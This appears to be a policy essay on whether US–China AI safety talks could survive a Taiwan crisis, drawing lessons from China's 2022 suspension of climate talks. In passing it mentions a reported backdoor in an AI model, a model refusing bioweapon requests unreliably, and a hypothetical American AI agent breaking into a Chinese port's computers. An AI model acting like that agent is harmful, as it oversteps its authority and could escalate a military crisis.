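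Lower-level contacts are also less independent than they look. John Podesta told E&E News in August 2022 that he suspected technical discussions on subjects such as methane could continue, but China cancelled the September meeting on methane. South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say* reports that Yang Yang, a climate scientist in Nanjing, worried about having fewer chances to work with Americans. Yang added that work with institutes tied to the US government was already restricted, so political limits on research predated Pelosi's visit.

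Unofficial meetings can even make official relations worse. Frank discussion can persuade a government that official talks are worth holding, but it can also persuade the government to give up on them. In March 2024 American and Chinese nuclear experts met in Shanghai, where a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory led the Chinese side. One regular Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" in the process. The experts' opinions reached senior Chinese officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that they contributed to the decision to suspend the official talks.

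Participants in unofficial talks may also expect too much from official ones. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the difference is probably a fair warning that ideas experts like can fail once governments have to commit to them.

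### Whether any subject can stand outside the relationship

Chinese officials and scholars argue that no subject can be separated from the political relationship. After the suspension, Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences returned to Wang Yi's image of an oasis, telling China Dialogue that the "desertification" of relations had left climate cooperation in a precarious balance. The best argument for this view is that agreements such as the Sunnylands Statement have no court or inspectors to enforce them, so each government has to take the other's word. If Beijing believes that Washington has broken its promise to keep relations with Taiwan unofficial, it has some reason to doubt American promises on climate too.

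But China does not apply the argument consistently. If trust were essential to all cooperation, the trade talks should have stopped in 2022, because broken promises on trade are expensive. China's earlier behaviour also suggests that climate talks can be kept separate. Scott Moore of the University of Pennsylvania told Deccan Herald that both sides had tried to keep them separate, and China did so for a year and a half while its officials said it couldn't be done.

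Separating issues has some precedent among rivals with little trust in each other. Shattuck's main example is Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's agreement in the 1980s to separate a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a wider arms control package. That was easier than separating climate from Taiwan, because Gorbachev was separating one set of weapons from another and had no territorial claim at stake.

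Musgrave describes a choice closer to this one. President Richard Nixon used the return of US-occupied Okinawa to make Japan limit its textile exports. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American textile companies, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link trade and security in their case. Musgrave concludes that a leader's power may lie more in resisting linkage than in forcing it. Xi has at least as much freedom as Nixon had to decide which issues to link.

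The main American objection to linkage is that accepting it rewards coercion. If Washington cancels a visit to save the climate talks, Beijing learns that threatening talks works and has a reason to do it again, and perhaps to open new talks partly for that purpose. The objection is serious, and Lithuania's experience gives it some support. Shattuck recounts that China boycotted Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in its capital. Lithuania found other markets, and in 2026 Beijing agreed to reopen its own diplomatic office there, though at a lower level than an embassy headed by an ambassador. But Washington cannot find another partner to replace China in climate talks, because China produces a third of the world's emissions.

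The Trump administration's handling of arms sales in 2026 has made the objection harder for Washington to use. In June, Rubio told senators that "paused" was the wrong word for the $14 billion package (Taipei Times, *Taiwan arms sale under review, not 'paused'*, 2026). In September, David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said that Trump and Xi were still discussing future arms sales to Taiwan (Finley, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, 2026). Perdue denied that Trump was appeasing Xi and said Trump had presented the sales as routine, even asking Xi whether he wanted to buy American weapons himself.

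In 1982 Washington assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. Discussing the sales with Beijing is not quite the same as consulting it, but Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that pressure gets Washington to listen to their objections.

The United States has often used linkage too. Nixon threatened to cancel a summit with the Soviet Union unless it limited its support for North Vietnam, much as China reportedly threatened to cancel the Washington summit in 2026. In 1993 President Bill Clinton tied China's trade status to its human rights record, but he dropped the condition a year later although China had made no progress. This record makes it hard for Washington to object to linkage in general. It has a better case against linkage that harms third countries, as suspending climate talks can.

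Shattuck wants the two governments to agree not to suspend important talks in response to disputes. But Beijing would be giving up a threat it finds useful and would want something in return, most likely on Taiwan. That would tie the talks to a dispute again, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Instead of a concession on Taiwan, Washington could offer its own promise not to walk away from the talks. Beijing might value that, but no president can bind the next one, and Beijing has already seen two climate channels end when Trump took office.

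## What carries over from climate to AI, and what does not

The climate talks resumed after China suspended them over Taiwan. AI talks might not follow the same course, because the two subjects differ in what each government can gain, hide or lose.

### What a country gains by acting alone

Most of the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions goes to other countries, so each country has a reason to wait for others to act. Some AI safety measures don't have this problem. A government that makes its companies test a model before release protects its own banks and hospitals first, so it would want the tests even if the other country did nothing.

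*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) adopts a version in which neither side makes its safety measures depend on the other's, and officials simply compare methods. It cites the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control, so the two only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

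The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research. The United States might gain by publishing its methods for controlling AI models even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could build those methods into models that people everywhere download for free.

Slowing AI development alone is harder than cutting emissions alone. A country that cuts emissions alone gets at least a share of the benefit, while one that pauses AI may lose its lead and still face the danger from its rival's models. Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

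Domestic testing doesn't remove the danger from foreign models either. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Beijing probably worries, as the Center for American Progress suggests, that an American company will rush out a model it can't control.

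AI talks about testing and security should be easier to protect than climate talks. Each government could keep most of its safety measures if the talks were suspended, so Beijing would gain less by threatening to suspend them. Talks about a joint slowdown would be more vulnerable, because neither side would keep slowing down if it thought the other had stopped doing so.

### A subject that is also a source of power

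Climate talks also involved commercial disputes, such as the one over solar panels. But a Chinese engineer who learns from an American how to seal a leaking gas well gains no military advantage. With AI, a method for finding flaws in a bank's software can be used to repair them or to attack the bank.

Even supporters of AI talks therefore want to restrict what the two sides share. Singer would let them compare ways of testing models for extreme risks, but not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from the same problem, that the United States has an interest in the safety of Chinese AI but doesn't want to pass on technology while improving it.

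The rivalry also makes requests for restraint look suspicious. Kimmel compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China seems to prefer catching up first to negotiating while it is behind. He thinks Beijing may see a deal to limit AI as a covert way to contain China's rise. A commentary in China-US Focus, a website on US–China relations, argues that both governments believe a country that misses its chance in AI will lose its competitive dominance. It predicts that tensions over AI will stay "comprehensive and intense".

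The US and China quarreled often over AI in the months before the September 2026 summit. Xiao recounts that Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US imposed such measures before the Shenzhen meeting in November, but the presidents still met.

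On balance, AI's importance to national power makes the AI talks harder to protect. They have more opponents in both capitals than the climate talks had, and a Chinese official who wanted to stop them during a Taiwan crisis could cite grievances about AI as well as Taiwan. One advantage is that powerful people such as Bessent take an interest.

### What each side can see of the other

Scientists can estimate a country's emissions from how much coal, oil and gas it burns, and a new coal plant is hard to hide. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

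The United States and China have a poor record with agreements that depend on hidden facts. Kimmel gives the example of a short-lived agreement from Xi's 2015 visit to the United States, in which the two sides promised not to knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Whether a hack broke the agreement depended partly on its intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge that.

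The Cold War is a more hopeful example. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of missile data. They admit that the comparison is incomplete. Copies of an AI model, which is a set of computer files, would be much harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

Chinese researchers also have less access to the strongest American models than American researchers have to China's. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their leading models, so American researchers can test them without Beijing's permission. Anthropic, however, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown flaws in software. In July 2026 the US government was still restricting a more capable version, Mythos 5, to approved American users, according to MacCarthy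 and Schonander. China may therefore need official talks more than the United States does to understand the other side's best models.

Binding limits on AI are harder to maintain during a Taiwan crisis than an emissions target, because each side could suspect the other of cheating and have no way to check. This problem matters much less for an exchange of testing methods, since either side can try out a method for itself.

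### Which side would miss the talks

In 2022 the United States wanted the climate talks more than China did, which made them a good target for Chinese retaliation over Taiwan. With AI, the side that wants talks more has changed several times. Biden's officials pursued them, Trump's showed little interest at first, and in 2026 both governments agreed to them. Just before the Shenzhen summit, Xi was the one promoting AI cooperation (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

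Some evidence suggests that Chinese concern about AI risk is real. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a worry. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

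The most encouraging difference from climate may be that both governments could feel about equally threatened by AI. Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that this would be the best protection against Chinese demands for concessions. If suspending talks would hurt Beijing as much as Washington, Beijing would have much less reason to threaten it.

Chinese leaders also said that climate cooperation served all mankind, but they suspended it anyway. Xiao complains that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the AI dialogue, which is odd if it badly wants the dialogue. Older military channels are another reason for caution. Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, says the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk, with Washington seeking to make encounters at sea and in the air safer. The incident channel could have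 the same problem if Beijing came to believe that it mainly benefited the US.

### Taiwan makes the chips

Taiwan was irrelevant to the content of the climate talks, but it is central to AI because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on. A blockade would threaten that supply, so a dispute over the island could quickly become one over who can build advanced AI.

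AI talks would be harder than climate talks to keep separate from tensions over Taiwan. Beijing's decision to link methane to Pelosi's visit was purely tactical, but AI and Taiwan are partly related in substance. If American and Chinese officials ever discussed limits on computing power, for example, they would be discussing chips that mostly come from Taiwan, which China claims.

Both countries would suffer if war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. That gives them a reason to avoid war but little reason to keep talking, because China can suspend a dialogue without damaging the factories.

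Another difference is that an AI accident would be far more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage with or without one. If an American AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese port while Chinese warships surrounded Taiwan, Beijing might think an attack had begun. Such a crisis is also when the talks are most likely to stop, even though the two governments would then most need to understand each other.

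AI negotiators would also have fewer chances to meet without arranging it. In 2022 a UN conference brought Kerry and Xie to the same building about three months after China suspended climate talks. AI has no gathering that both governments feel as much pressure to attend, and some AI institutions have formed on rival sides. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, left China out. China has since launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led project on AI supply chains.

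### What 466 days would mean for AI

The Sunnylands Statement came 466 days after China suspended the climate talks. AI would progress a great deal during a break that long. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of what models can do, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 18 points in 466 days.

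Eighteen points is roughly the gap between two OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro. In September 2024 o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, scored 136.6. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, 455 days later. The table applies the same rate to other breaks in US–China talks.

| Break | Approximate length | Progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate: suspension to the Bali summit | 101 days | 4 points |
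| Climate: suspension to the Sunnylands Statement | 466 days | 18 points |
| Theater commanders: cancellation to their next talk | 25 months | 29 points |
| Official AI talks: Geneva to New York | 28 months | 33 points |

The last of these breaks did happen in AI talks, although Taiwan did not cause it. OpenAI released GPT-4o, then the highest-scoring model at 128.8, the day before the Geneva meeting of May 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, and the two governments still had not held another round.

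The clearest harm to climate work from the 466 days was the working group's late start, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on emissions. At 2025 rates, the two countries emit about 28 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 466 days. If the working group would have cut that by 1% from its first day, which is an invented and generous figure, the delay added 0.28 billion tonnes, or about two days of the world's emissions.

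The two losses are hard to compare, because the 18 points only measure how much AI changed in that time. AI companies would probably have made most of the same progress even if officials had met every week. The index's scale is also arbitrary. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. The index measures ability, not danger, and the rate measured since 2024 may not continue.

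The example does show how quickly the work of AI talks goes out of date. When the climate working group finally started, its 2022 agenda was still usable, because methane leaks from a coal mine in much the same way from year to year. Safety tests designed for o1-mini, however, would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2 Pro. Just after the Geneva meeting, Ruhl (2024) warned in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that measures tied to current AI abilities would stay relevant for only a few months.

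Some delays in addressing AI risk are impossible to make up. A country that misses a year of emissions cuts can cut more later, though the extra gas warms the planet in the meantime. But once a company has released a dangerous model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

Even if all these differences are right, the climate precedent is limited evidence of how the AI talks would fare. China suspended the climate talks over Taiwan only once, and its reasons may have had little to do with climate. The AI talks also run through the officials who handle trade, and China did not suspend the trade talks in 2022. If the AI talks survive the next Taiwan crisis, it may be because the same officials handle trade.

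### Why a warning line differs from a negotiation

A negotiation can stop for three months and resume from the same draft. A warning line is different because almost all its value lies in a few hours that nobody can predict. If the line is suspended for three months and the decade's one serious incident happens during that time, it may fail completely.

Ruhl imagines an American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell Chinese forces immediately that the drone's behavior was unintended. No treaty or exchange of testing methods would help at that moment.

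The model for such a line is the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Before that, the Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger, and later recalled that he could only hope the man wouldn't stop on the way. The two governments went on to use the line dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy.

Washington and Beijing have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, with much worse results. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided in 2001. China did not use the defence link during Pelosi's visit and refused a call after the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on the defence link also require 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless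 while an AI system was spreading through a power grid.

The record isn't entirely bad. In 2020 American officials reportedly used the defence link to reassure Chinese commanders, who feared a surprise attack, that the US was not planning one. Beijing wanted to hear from the Americans in that case because it was the side that was afraid.

Beijing has a reason besides anger for disliking hotlines. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus argues that Washington stresses managing crises after they begin as an excuse for its own military provocations, whereas China wants Washington not to provoke them in the first place. On this view, a reliable hotline makes it safer for the US to fly spy planes near China. The argument has some merit for spy planes but doesn't work for AI accidents, because a hotline is unlikely to make companies more careless with their models. However, during a Taiwan crisis,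 Beijing may not believe that an AI incident was an accident.

When China suspended the climate talks, it announced the decision and had to respond to complaints from around the world. But a government can abandon a warning hotline without saying so, just by not answering calls. A public promise not to suspend talks would therefore do little to protect the September 2026 incident channel, whose published terms don't mention Taiwan anyway.

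A written alert might work better than a call. The recipient could read it and act on it without being seen to talk to the other side, and would mostly hurt itself by ignoring it. Elmgren and Koh propose a similar idea, a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about incidents without discussing blame. They would place it in civilian agencies because military contacts are especially prone to political disruption. The two sides would exchange routine messages so that the channel is already working when an emergency comes. Civilian status would offer only limited protection, since in 2022 China also cut civilian contact on climate and drugs.

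*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) also proposes regular meetings to agree on definitions and review incidents, modelled on the maritime safety talks between the two militaries. It argues that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022. They later resumed and apparently continued after the record arms sale of December 2025, so they are a good precedent for restarting talks after a crisis, but weak evidence that talks would stay open at its height.

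Xiao suggests starting with just named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into a fuller system. Each government would then at least know whom to call, though the other might not answer.

### What former negotiators think is possible

In the 2026 survey where former US officials saw little chance of progress on most AI topics, Kimmel asked participants to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The participants were seven former officials, all of whom had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II meetings on it.

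Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable, though the AI safety group thought them more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that models could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials gave two topics a better than even chance, and only one of them, nuclear risk, is among these four. Kimmel still recommends starting with the other three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. A working group could begin with exchanges of information that require little of either government and become more ambitious later.

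The survey is a useful collection of informed opinion, but it had so few participants, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, that its numbers could easily have come out differently. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 moves the average by more than half a point. The official group included no former Chinese officials, although Beijing's willingness is half of what makes a topic feasible. Kimmel also asked about every kind of obstacle at once, so the ratings can't show which topics would best survive a Taiwan crisis.

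Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, in which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents on AI in English and Chinese. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on the need to tell users how AI systems work, which is a reasonable topic for talks but has little to do with catastrophic risk. They collected the documents in April 2024, before most of the progress described above. The climate talks also showed that two governments can describe a risk in similar words and still refuse to meet about it.

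### What the talks are for

Some Chinese institutions treat AI as a pillar of the US–China relationship, much as the two governments described climate in 2013. Just before the May 2026 summit, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily named AI safety and climate change as shared challenges, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected Beijing think tank, names AI as one area where the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability".

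Presidents pay more attention to AI talks when the talks are a pillar of the US–China relationship. The AI dialogue exists because Trump and Xi wanted results from their summits, and a purely technical exchange might never have started. But this prominence also makes the talks a convenient way to show displeasure. Xi warned in Shenzhen that Taiwan could cause major setbacks in relations, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported.

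Others want a narrow technical exchange, separate from other disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Neither side would offer concessions, and export controls would not be discussed. They argue against Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants the dialogue to lead to some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But McGuire agrees with them that export controls should be handled separately.

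In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, but they have not published any red lines, so MacCarthy and Schonander were only partly too cautious.

Keeping an agenda technical doesn't protect it from leaders who are looking for something to suspend. The climate working group was also a fairly narrow exchange among specialists, and China stopped it before its first meeting. AI Safety in China reports a different objection from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who says China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment systems that Washington had designed alone. Even a list of tests can therefore be political. The better argument for a narrow exchange is that it limits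 the damage when meetings stop, because each side can keep acting if it is acting for its own reasons.

A more sceptical group thinks Beijing would use the talks for delay or leverage. Kimmel sets out their case but doesn't share their conclusion. They argue that China has an incentive to concede little and draw out negotiations while the situation moves in its favour, and that it has been slow to enforce earlier promises on trade and cybersecurity. It may also use the same words differently, so that "secure and controllable" AI could mean AI that protects its users or AI that is free from foreign technology.

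Kimmel accepts much of this but replies that it counts more against careless agreements than against talks. Washington can leave censorship and export controls out of the talks, protect itself at home, and still discuss dangers that threaten both countries. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, makes a more hard-headed case in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). Chu says talks let the United States see where Chinese AI is going, understand its weaknesses, and even learn how to exploit them. That argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give those in Beijing a good reason to avoid talks.

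The worry about delay is the weaker half of the sceptics' case, because Washington has not so far delayed any measures for the AI dialogue. It tightened chip controls in November while the talks were under way. The worry would be much more serious if officials began to postpone export controls or safety rules until the next round.

The worry that Beijing would use AI talks as leverage is harder to dismiss after it suspended climate talks in August 2022 and after the reported threat to cancel the September 2026 summit. Washington's best protection is to depend less on the talks. If Beijing suspended an exchange of testing methods, the United States could still test its own models and send warnings about incidents, so Beijing could demand little in return for resuming the exchange. A joint slowdown of AI development would give Beijing more leverage, because Washington could not continue it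 alone and might have to make concessions to get Beijing to rejoin.
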